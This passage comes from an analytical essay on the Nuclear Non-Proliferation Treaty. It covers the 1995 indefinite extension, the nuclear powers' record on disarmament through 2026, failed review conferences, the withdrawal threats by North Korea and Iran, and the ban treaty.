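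The Americans tried to bypass the Egyptian delegation by appealing directly to President Hosni Mubarak. He did not take a call from Vice President Al Gore, and Clinton sent him a letter. Mubarak told his diplomats to continue. On the evening before the extension, the negotiators still had no agreed text. Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which were also outside the NPT, objected to being named beside Israel, and Egypt would not sponsor a resolution that left Israel out. The depositary states took over as sponsors, with Weston agreeing for Britain by telephone without reading the resolution.

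Egypt's threat to call a vote was credible because carrying it out would have done Egypt little harm. A vote would not have ended the treaty, on which Egypt also relied, but it would have shown that states were divided over the extension. The Americans made concessions to prevent that, though only modest ones, as one would expect when the treaty itself was not at risk. The resolution set no date for a zone and placed no obligation on Israel, and Fahmy said his delegation was careful not to claim victory at home.

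The non-nuclear states as a group could probably have got more. American participants said in Rotterdam that Washington had been willing to consider legally binding security assurances if the extension required them, but it never had to offer them. China's refusal to change its own position would have made a joint promise by all five nuclear powers difficult, but the United States had evidently come to New York prepared to make a concession. The Acronym Institute suggests that the United States may also have been prepared to fall back on a rolling 25-year extension, although Russia was firmly against it. Graham denied that the United States would have voted for anything less than permanence, then wondered aloud whether it might have changed its mind at the last minute. Because the Non-Aligned Movement was divided, this was never tested.

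The conference had not finished reviewing the treaty when the extension passed. Over the final day and a half, delegations tried to agree on a declaration about how the parties had kept their promises and what they should do next. Canada, Australia and Japan, which had all supported indefinite extension, now joined other Western states in asking the nuclear powers to accept some criticism of their record and a programme for the future. The nuclear powers refused to identify clear steps or a timetable. The talks might have failed anyway, because time was short and the committee on disarmament had been badly chaired. But with the extension already passed, the nuclear powers could refuse without putting it at risk. The conference closed on 12 May without a declaration.

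## What the nuclear powers did afterwards, 1995 to 2026

China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May 1995, less than three days after the conference closed. Rauf (2020), in *25 Years After the Indefinite Extension of The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, points out that China must have been preparing the test while its diplomats in New York were agreeing to "utmost restraint". France began a series of six tests in September. A senior French official said that France had broken no understanding because the conference had not asked for a moratorium.

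### The test ban

Even so, the nuclear powers came closer to keeping their promise of a test ban than any of their other promises. India blocked the text in the Geneva disarmament conference, which works by consensus, so the treaty's supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it by a vote in September 1996, within the deadline set in New York.

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia (Kimball, 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*). The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. None of the five nuclear powers has acknowledged a nuclear explosion since 1996, a real change from the Cold War. But the United States now accuses China of a secret test in 2020, and President Donald Trump has threatened to resume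 American testing.

The nuclear powers continued to cooperate at first after the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995. They finished negotiating the test-ban treaty even though the non-nuclear states had given up their vote on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the test-ban talks had begun in 1994, before that vote. Progress stopped at ratification, for which the 1995 decision set no date.

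### The other promises

The promised treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons does not exist. In May 2020, 25 years after the parties called for immediate negotiations, Rauf recorded that negotiations had still not begun. The nuclear powers share the blame with Pakistan, which is outside the NPT. Pakistan has for years used the consensus rule in Geneva to block negotiations, because a ban would leave it with less material than India.

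Nuclear exporters broke their promise to supply only countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. The United States reached a nuclear agreement with India in 2005, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group then made an exception for India in 2008. Rauf calls both steps explicit violations of the 1995 principles. They also made treaty membership less valuable, since India gained access to nuclear trade without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the non-nuclear states have not received the legally binding security assurances that the 1995 text raised as a possibility.

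### Cuts in the arsenals

The five nuclear powers had about 40,000 warheads in 1995, according to estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen reproduced in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. At the start of 2026 they had about 11,700, based on the country totals that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. Taken alone, this 71 per cent fall looks like the "systematic and progressive efforts" that the nuclear powers had promised.

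Almost all of the reduction came from the United States and Russia. Britain, France and China together had about 1,200 warheads in 1995 and have about the same number now, because China's arsenal has grown while the other two have shrunk. Agreements between the United States and Russia only partly explain their cuts. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of these agreements, but they never required either side to destroy warheads and did not cover tactical weapons or warheads in storage, as Kristensen and Norris (2013) explain in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*. Some of the largest withdrawals followed parallel announcements by George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, without a treaty.

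The non-nuclear states took no part in these deals. American and Soviet (later Russian) diplomats cited the deals at the review conferences as proof that their governments were carrying out Article VI, but there is little sign that pressure from the conferences brought them about.

The cuts in usable weapons have stopped. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads available for military use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The overall total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads.

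### The expiry of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it let inspectors count the warheads on a missile for the first time. It would expire after ten years, with the option of a single five-year extension.

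The expiry of START I in December 2009 helped produce New START, because the American and Russian governments wanted inspections back. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2010 that without a new treaty the United States could neither limit Russian forces nor see what Russia was doing. In 2021, two days before New START was due to expire, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend it.

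By 2026 the option to extend New START had been used, and relations were much worse. Russia had suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

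The deadline failed because the American government no longer regarded a lapse as the worst outcome. It wanted a treaty that covered Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal, and New START covered neither. Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, pointed out that the United States had warheads in storage that it could deploy. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia might be able to add warheads faster. If she is right, the United States misjudged how it would fare without it, but the non-nuclear states could not have corrected the mistake because they were not parties to the treaty.

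Russia said in February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. In late September, just after Trump had called for three-way talks that would include China, a Kremlin spokesman said new talks were "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). Three weeks later Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said he saw no grounds for resuming the dialogue, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026).

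### The reviews from 2000 to 2022

The 2000 review conference, the first after the treaty became permanent, gave the non-nuclear states stronger written commitments than any earlier review. The parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, with help from the New Agenda Coalition, a small group of states that included Ireland, Mexico and South Africa. The nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, a firmer commitment than the "ultimate goal" of 1995. Other steps called for the test ban to enter into force early, for a fissile material treaty within five years, and for the United States and Russia to bring START II into force while preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences.

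The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. That also ended START II, because the Russian parliament had tied it to agreements on missile defence that the American Senate never approved. By the 2005 review conference, the parties disagreed about whether the 13 steps still counted. The George W. Bush administration would not accept them as a standard for judging its record, while Egypt insisted on them and on the Middle East resolution. Arguments over the agenda took up much of the month, and the conference ended without an agreed text.

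The 2010 review succeeded. Obama had endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and he signed New START less than four weeks before the conference opened. The parties adopted a 64-point action plan and called for a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone, but that conference never met. Potter and Bidgood (2025), in *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, found that by 2025 most governments were reluctant even to discuss whether states were keeping to the action plan. Potter and Bidgood blame the nuclear powers for much of this, but add that many non-nuclear states were willing to defer to those powers.

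No review has produced an agreed document since 2010. In 2015 the United States, supported by Britain and Canada, rejected a proposal for a new conference on the Middle East zone. Israel opposed the plan but was not a party to the treaty, so the United States in effect vetoed the plan on Israel's behalf. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final text because the text referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied.

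Neither conference broke down over the pace of disarmament, but this does not mean that the non-nuclear states were satisfied. Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the quarrels over the Middle East and Ukraine hid wide disappointment with drafts that most people thought weak. The nuclear powers had removed most of what they disliked before the final day.

### How consensus protects the nuclear powers

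They could do this because the conferences adopt a final document only if no party objects. Russia can block a sentence that criticises it, and the United States can block one that sets a date for American cuts. The president of the conference therefore has to soften or drop any passage that a determined government will not accept. As a result, a nuclear power rarely has to block a document openly and may only need to make clear that it would.

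Non-nuclear states have the same veto, but it is much less useful to them. They can block a weak text, which has some value because it denies the nuclear powers an endorsement, but they cannot obtain anything by doing so.

Consensus is a custom rather than a legal requirement. Potter and Bidgood point out that the rules of procedure adopted in 1975 explicitly allow votes on matters of substance. The non-nuclear states would probably win such a vote. Arms Control Today's *The NPT at 50* (2020) counted 26 non-nuclear states that relied on American nuclear weapons for protection. Those states, the five nuclear powers and a few newer allies make up about a quarter of the 130 states that attended in 2026, too few to defeat a motion that everyone else supported.

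The nuclear powers could ignore a document passed by vote over their opposition more easily than one they had accepted. Voting could also destroy the habit of agreement that the non-nuclear states rely on for their own priorities, such as inspections and nuclear trade. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, has suggested, as a compromise, that the final document list both the agreed recommendations and those that some parties rejected. One government could then no longer remove a criticism altogether, although it would still not have to act on it.

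### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had warned that the treaty could lose its credibility if the conference failed again. He circulated a first draft unusually early to leave time for bargaining. He later said he had put forward four versions, but Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, count five. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight.

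The section on disarmament lost the most. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the drafters removed or weakened between the first version and the last, including language on the urgency of disarmament and criticism of the growth and modernisation of arsenals. The list also includes references to a successor to New START, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a halt to the production of fissile material. A statement that the indefinite extension of the treaty did not imply the indefinite possession of nuclear weapons was dropped as too contentious. Delegations from every group had made this point when they accepted the extension in 1995.

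The nuclear powers agreed on little else. The United States criticised China's nuclear build-up and proposed talks among several nuclear states. China's representative replied that the United States was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others and that China had no interest in the talks. Even so, Flatoff and Kimball report, the five worked together to remove specific commitments. An earlier draft would have committed them to begin negotiations, but the last version called only for "constructive dialogue", which it said "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

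The non-nuclear states did win one argument. The United States tried to delete support for the test-ban treaty, but most other parties insisted on keeping it. The final draft included a call for the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty and maintain their testing moratoriums. The American representative said at the end that his government had been prepared to accept this version. A nuclear power will not veto every passage it dislikes, particularly when few other governments share its objection and the passage creates no new legal duty.

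Shortly after midnight on the last day, Viet issued a draft with further deletions. It dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme and the reference to safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant, both apparently because of Russian objections. It also dropped a paragraph on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries and weakened a plan to make the nuclear powers answer questions about their record. Earlier versions had required them to present national reports in open discussion during every review cycle. Elbahtimy, who was in the room, writes that the new draft required this only in the next cycle, in a private session.

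One paragraph was still in brackets, meaning it was unsettled. It expressed concern about states that had not complied with inspections and ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and gone to war with Iran again in February 2026. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities was gone.

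Viet could still have put the text to the conference, which would have forced one of the two governments to object in public, depending on the wording he chose. The presidents in 2015 and 2022 had both submitted their final drafts, as Wan (2026) notes in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*. Viet decided against it, explaining that he wanted to remain neutral and that there was clearly no consensus. His decision spared both governments the embarrassment of blocking an agreement, about the only penalty a review conference can impose.

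The United States then proposed adopting the section on improving future reviews as a separate decision. Russia and China opposed this, as did Iran, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Ireland complained on behalf of the New Agenda Coalition that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. Elbahtimy found, however, that many of the treaty's traditional supporters had become indifferent to the draft by the end because so little was left in it.

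The American representative suggested that the meeting might have made the review process irrelevant. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' head of disarmament, stressed that everyone's legal obligations remained in force. The next review is due in 2031.

### Did the deadline produce more than permanence?

If the prospect of an extension vote gave the non-nuclear states leverage, they should have done better at the four reviews before 1995 than at the six since. Two of the four, in 1975 and 1985, produced an agreed declaration, compared with two of the six. But the earlier declarations contained less. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, the 1975 text expressed "serious concern" that the arms race was continuing and urged the nuclear powers to try harder. In 1985 the non-aligned and neutral states drafted resolutions calling for a moratorium on testing and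 a freeze on nuclear arms. They agreed not to put these to a vote so that the conference could reach consensus, and settled for having them printed in the final document.

The reviews of 1980 and 1990 failed because the parties could not agree whether the nuclear powers were carrying out Article VI. The 1990 failure especially weakens the case that a deadline creates leverage, because it came at the last review before the extension vote, when the nuclear powers had good reason to keep the other parties content. The non-nuclear states wanted a test ban above all, but the conference ended without agreement on one.

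Warhead numbers give another comparison. The averages below use Norris and Kristensen's estimates up to 2009 and those of Kristensen and colleagues for 2026.

| Period | Warheads of the five nuclear powers | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | 47,600 to 64,500 | +1,700 |
| 1985–1990 | 64,500 to 59,200 | −1,100 |
| 1990–1995 | 59,200 to 40,300 | −3,800 |
| 1995–2000 | 40,300 to 32,600 | −1,500 |
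| 2000–2009 | 32,600 to 23,100 | −1,100 |
| 2009–2026 | 23,100 to 11,700 | −700 |

The fastest cuts came in the five years before the vote, which could suggest that the deadline mattered. But the Soviet Union collapsed in those same years, leaving both governments with thousands of weapons they no longer needed and that Russia could hardly afford to maintain. The arsenals had grown by about 17,000 warheads between 1975 and 1985, despite the distant prospect of a vote. They began to shrink in 1987, eight years before the vote, and kept shrinking after it. The cuts may have slowed after 1995 because the weapons that were easiest to give up were already gone.

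The end of the Cold War thus makes it impossible to tell from the totals what effect the deadline had. But it does not fully explain how the reviews went. Chatham House points to 1985, when American and Soviet arsenals were close to their peak but the two governments still worked together to get an agreed declaration. They may have had the coming vote in mind, but they also shared an interest in stopping other countries from building weapons. The 2010 review succeeded when both had recently signed a treaty and wanted to show it off. Whether Washington and Moscow wanted a conference to succeed seems to have mattered more than whether a vote lay ahead.

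The approaching vote probably produced some smaller concessions. Non-nuclear states had been asking for better security assurances since at least the 1970s. On 11 April 1995, six days before the extension conference opened, the Security Council adopted a resolution on the subject, and the nuclear powers had just updated their individual promises. The timing is hard to explain without the vote. The promises were still not legally binding, and many non-nuclear states said they fell short. The 1996 date for the test ban was probably another such concession. The nuclear powers accepted it as part of the extension bargain, although they were already negotiating the treaty.

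### Lost leverage or a treaty preserved

Several governments predicted in 1995 that permanence would weaken the pressure to disarm. Indonesia said it would remove the sense of urgency from Article VI, and Malaysia called it a "carte blanche" for the nuclear powers. Rauf, who had helped Canada collect signatures for permanence, wrote 25 years later that many of its supporters, including Dhanapala, now recognised that these warnings had come true.

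The last three reviews support this view. In 2026 the nuclear powers removed commitments that they or their predecessors had accepted, and the only penalty was a few critical speeches. If a vote on the treaty's future had been due in the next few years, they would have had a reason to keep some of those commitments. They might also have tried harder to avoid three failures in a row, because each one would have given undecided governments an argument against renewal.

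The opposing view, close to Bunn's before the vote, is that many non-nuclear states had a great deal to lose if the treaty lapsed. Chatham House notes that far fewer states have the bomb than analysts feared in the 1960s, and that the treaty provides the legal basis for inspections. Unlike a nuclear power, which can at least threaten nuclear retaliation, a non-nuclear state without a protector has no such deterrent against a neighbour that acquires the bomb. The danger did not end in the 1960s, since Potter and Bidgood see renewed interest in nuclear weapons even among some ostensibly friendly states.

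A single 25-year extension of the NPT would have run out in 2020. The pandemic delayed that year's review until 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. New START shows what can happen when a treaty comes up for renewal at such a time. The comparison is imperfect because either Washington or Moscow could let New START lapse by doing nothing, whereas a majority of the NPT's parties could have renewed it over the objections of a few, if the text had allowed a second extension.

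Indonesia's 1995 proposal, under which only a majority could have stopped the next 25-year period, would have avoided most of this danger. A majority in 2020 would have meant at least 96 of the 191 parties, so the treaty would almost certainly have continued. The threat to end it would also have been weak, because that many parties would have had to seem ready to give it up. At the 2026 conference, after two failed reviews and the end of New START, governments that were angry about the lack of disarmament still declared their support for the treaty.

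A renewal vote in 2020 would therefore probably not have forced the nuclear powers to disarm. The non-nuclear states might have won concessions like those of 1995, such as a dated promise, a better statement on security assurances, and perhaps regular questioning of the nuclear powers about their arsenals. Whether these modest gains would have justified the risk depends on how likely the vote was to go wrong, but they are more than the non-nuclear states have obtained from any review since 2010.

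## Threats to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After 1995 the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse, but each of them could still threaten to leave it. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and left ten years later. Iran has threatened to leave several times since June 2025.

### How a state leaves

The Security Council cannot veto a withdrawal under Article X.1, but under the United Nations Charter it can declare the exit a threat to peace, impose sanctions, and order the state to stop its nuclear work, whether or not the state is still a party to the treaty. In a 2009 resolution, the Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

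The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty are all permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each holds a veto. A state that withdrew because they had not disarmed would have to explain its decision to the governments it was accusing. Any one of them could block a resolution in that state's favour, and if all five agreed, they would need only four more votes to impose sanctions on it.

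Lawyers have not settled whether a failure to disarm could count as one of the "extraordinary events" that Article X.1 requires. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that Article VI obliges states to conclude negotiations on disarmament as well as begin them, which supports the argument that it could. But half a century of slow progress is hard to call an event, so a state would have a stronger case if it cited something specific, such as a new nuclear test or the expiry of New START. It would also have to say how this endangered its own supreme interests. No other party can overrule its judgment on that, so the main obstacle is how other governments would react.

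The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers a second route. As Pretorius and Sauer (2022) explain in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, a material breach by one party gives the others grounds to suspend or end a treaty. A party commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties would have to agree unanimously to end the NPT for everyone on this ground. The parties would also disagree about whether a breach had occurred. The nuclear powers would point to their smaller arsenals, and most other states to the modernisation of the remaining weapons.

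The Vienna Convention, as quoted in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. A new arms race would hardly qualify, since governments negotiated the NPT during one. Article X.1 of the NPT is easier to use than either Vienna Convention rule, because the departing state does not have to prove that anyone broke the treaty.

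### North Korea, 1993 to 2003

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under the treaty until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to examine two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal, citing joint American and South Korean military exercises and the agency's supposed bias.

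The withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but did not threaten sanctions. American and North Korean diplomats then met in New York and issued a joint statement on 11 June. In it, the United States gave assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

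The larger payment followed a second crisis. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The Clinton administration considered sanctions and air strikes. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped to restart talks, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. Its main terms were:

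| North Korea | United States |
|---|---|
| Freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant, and eventually dismantle them | Arrange the construction of two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003 |
| Let inspectors monitor the freeze | Supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready |
| Remain in the NPT | Give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons |
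| Comply fully with inspections once a significant part of the reactor project was complete | Move towards normal diplomatic and economic relations |

North Korea's threat to leave the treaty was credible because the country had little to lose. It had lost its main patron when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it received few of the treaty's benefits. The United States had much more at stake. A North Korean bomb might have led South Korea or Japan to want their own, and it would have been an awkward start to the campaign to make the treaty permanent in 1995.

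North Korea's plutonium probably mattered more than its notice of withdrawal. The notice brought it a high-level meeting and a statement in which Washington conceded little. The offer of reactors and oil came only after North Korea had unloaded the fuel from its reactor. A country with the same right to withdraw but no reactor would probably have received neither the meeting nor the offer.

The bargain lasted eight years. The reactor project was far behind schedule by October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium-enrichment programme. The international consortium in charge of the project stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. Pretorius and Sauer note that it assured the Security Council it would not acquire nuclear weapons, but it tested one in October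 2006.

North Korea argued that it needed only one day's notice because it had used up the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993. The treaty does not mention suspending a notice, so other governments thought the three months had to start again, which would have delayed the exit until April 2003. Others denied that a state could lawfully leave while violating its inspection agreement. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The parties have avoided a formal ruling. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chair took charge of North Korea's nameplate so the delegates would not have to decide whether it belonged on the table. The usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

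Sanctions were the main penalty for North Korea's weapons, but they were not immediate. The atomic energy agency referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but China opposed any penalty and the Council did nothing. The Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles and then a nuclear device, and it demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. By the end of 2017 it had banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and capped its oil imports. The sanctions were a response to the tests much more than to the withdrawal. They have been harder to enforce since 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

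### Iran's threats in 2025 and 2026

On 11 June 2025 Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Saeed Iravani, wrote to the Security Council that Iran might begin "the process of withdrawal from the NPT" if Britain, France and Germany restored the sanctions that the Council had lifted under a 2015 nuclear agreement. The state news agency IRNA (2025) published the warning. Within two weeks the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

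These attacks gave Iran a better legal case for leaving the treaty than any argument about disarmament could, because two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities under international inspection. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judged that Iran had "a fairly straightforward case" under the withdrawal clause. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors, but the government stayed in the treaty.

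The European governments went ahead anyway. In September 2025 the Security Council voted down a resolution that would have lifted the sanctions permanently, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. According to Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, an Iranian lawmaker told reporters that the country was ready to consider leaving the treaty. Iran did not leave, even though the event that Iravani had named in June had happened. This must have made its later threats less convincing.

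Iran renewed the threat after the United States and Israel attacked it again in February 2026. A few weeks before the review conference in New York, the lawmaker Malek Shariati introduced a bill requiring withdrawal, as Flatoff (2026) reported in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war in June, but the 60 days allowed to negotiate a final agreement ended in August without one. In September the atomic energy agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. According to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), new penalties were unlikely because China and Russia would oppose them.

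Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that month that Iran's decision on the NPT would depend on American behaviour. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) lists his conditions for ending the war, which included a halt to hostilities on all fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and the lifting of a naval blockade. On 1 November he narrowed the threat, saying Iran could leave if the attacks resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

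On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said Iran was still a party to the treaty and had not decided to withdraw, Sputnik reported. The same day Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said lawmakers had drafted and registered bills to leave the treaty and would act quickly once the leadership decided (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026).

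These threats have produced no clear gains. They did not prevent the sanctions, the second war or the referral to the Security Council. The memorandum of June 2026 was a real diplomatic result, but by then Iran had fired missiles and drones at American bases and tightened its control over the Strait of Hormuz. Those actions gave the United States enough reason to want an end to the fighting, even without any concern about the NPT.

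The threats may also have increased the danger to Iran. Behrooz Bayat, a former consultant to the atomic energy agency, told the German broadcaster DW that other countries would almost certainly see withdrawal as a signal of Iran's intentions. Some Iranian politicians share this worry. In September 2026 the lawmaker Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani argued that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that merely debating withdrawal in parliament could do the country further harm, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto.

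His argument points to a weakness in using the withdrawal clause as a bargaining tool. A state that gives notice tells its enemies what it may be planning three months before its withdrawal takes effect, and perhaps years before it has a bomb to deter them. North Korea could take that risk in 1993 because its artillery could hit Seoul, which made an American attack very dangerous. Iran's missiles, by contrast, had not prevented two bombing campaigns.

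Iran can also deny inspectors access, which is what its opponents want most, without leaving the treaty. It has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. On 29 November 2026 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that they could not return until the IAEA condemned the attacks, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026). Formally withdrawing would add little to this pressure and might make it harder for Russia and China to defend Iran in the Security Council.

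### A proposal to leave together

North Korea and Iran made their threats to get aid, relief from sanctions and protection from attack, not to make the nuclear powers disarm. Other governments took the threats seriously because each country might build a bomb. Most of the states that complain about Article VI have no plans to build one. If Ireland or Mexico left the treaty, for example, other governments would have little fear that it would build a weapon.

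Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer, political scientists in South Africa and Belgium, think these states could still use withdrawal if they left as a group. They start from the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that dissatisfied members of an organisation can complain or leave. In their view, 50 years of complaint have failed, and states that stay lend legitimacy to a treaty that the nuclear powers cite as permission to keep their weapons. They conclude that leaving would be a legitimate way for these states to withdraw their consent.

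A country that leaves the NPT by itself risks looking like another North Korea. The proposal therefore calls for a large group of states to leave together, all of which have good records with the inspectors, do not rely on a nuclear ally, and have already renounced nuclear weapons under another agreement. If they left because of broken disarmament promises, the stigma would fall on the nuclear powers. Pretorius and Sauer expect that this would divide those governments from some of their allies and part of their own public. If the NPT collapsed, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons or a new convention could replace it.

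Sergio Duarte, a Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2005 review conference, objected that the departing states would give up their only legal hold on the nuclear powers, the commitment in Article VI. Pretorius and Sauer reply that this loss has to be weighed against the legitimacy the states confer by staying. They have a point, since a promise nobody can enforce is not worth much, but the states gain nothing by giving it up unless the nuclear powers fear their withdrawal.

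The nuclear powers would fear the spread of nuclear weapons most, and the proposal is designed to prevent it. Pretorius and Sauer expect the great majority of departing states to remain without nuclear weapons and to transfer their inspection agreements to another treaty. This makes the plan much more responsible but removes most of its leverage, because the nuclear powers would lose some legitimacy and little else. They have already put up with three failed review conferences in a row, so they seem unlikely to give up weapons to avoid further embarrassment.

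The departing states could lose more. A standard inspection agreement under the NPT lasts only while the state is a party, so each departing state would need a new one. Pretorius and Sauer cite the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt's view that the ban treaty has stronger verification rules than the NPT, but those rules apply only to the ban treaty's own parties. Iran voted for the ban treaty in 2017 but has never joined it. If the NPT collapsed, Iran's neighbours would lose the main legal limit on its nuclear programme. Pretorius and Sauer accept that some states might acquire weapons after leaving, but they would blame the NPT's loss of legitimacy rather than the exit, a distinction that would matter little to a threatened neighbour.

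Such a group would also be hard to hold together. If the nuclear powers made concessions on disarmament, every non-nuclear state would benefit, including those that had stayed in the treaty, so each government would prefer that others took the risk. The first state to give notice would face the most pressure. The United States has proposed cutting off nuclear supplies to states that leave, making them return earlier purchases, and seeking Security Council sanctions. In 1995 the Non-Aligned Movement could not agree on how long to extend the treaty, a much less dangerous question than withdrawal.

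Governments could reduce this problem by pledging to give notice only when, say, 60 others had made the same pledge. None would then have to go first, and the three months' notice would leave time for an offer from the nuclear powers, as it did in 1993. But the pledge would still have to be credible, and few governments seem willing to make it. Pretorius and Sauer themselves acknowledge that there is "little official support for formal withdrawal".

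### The ban treaty

Most of the dissatisfied states stayed in the treaty and wrote a second one to ban nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and between 120 and 150 states attended each one. The nuclear powers boycotted the first two, expecting the effort to fade without them, but their absence made it easier for the other states to discuss a ban.

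The ban's supporters then went to the United Nations General Assembly, where no single state could block them. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. By September 2026 it had 75 parties and another 25 signatories, according to the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki's *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026).

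Pretorius and Sauer call the nuclear ban treaty a form of "exit without exiting", because its supporters rejected the nuclear powers' control over when and how to negotiate disarmament. The supporters describe it as a way of carrying out Article VI. The treaty has let them protest without giving up inspections, nuclear trade or their neighbours' promises under the NPT. The non-nuclear states that wrote it made it permanent, with no extension vote. As under the NPT, a party can leave only by citing extraordinary events, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of three.

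No nuclear power has joined the ban treaty or agreed to disarm because of it. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2017 that they would never sign. In 2020, shortly before the treaty took effect, the United States urged governments that had joined to withdraw their support. American officials evidently thought the ban could do their country some harm, perhaps by turning public opinion in allied countries against nuclear weapons. But lobbying small states was far easier than disarming would have been.

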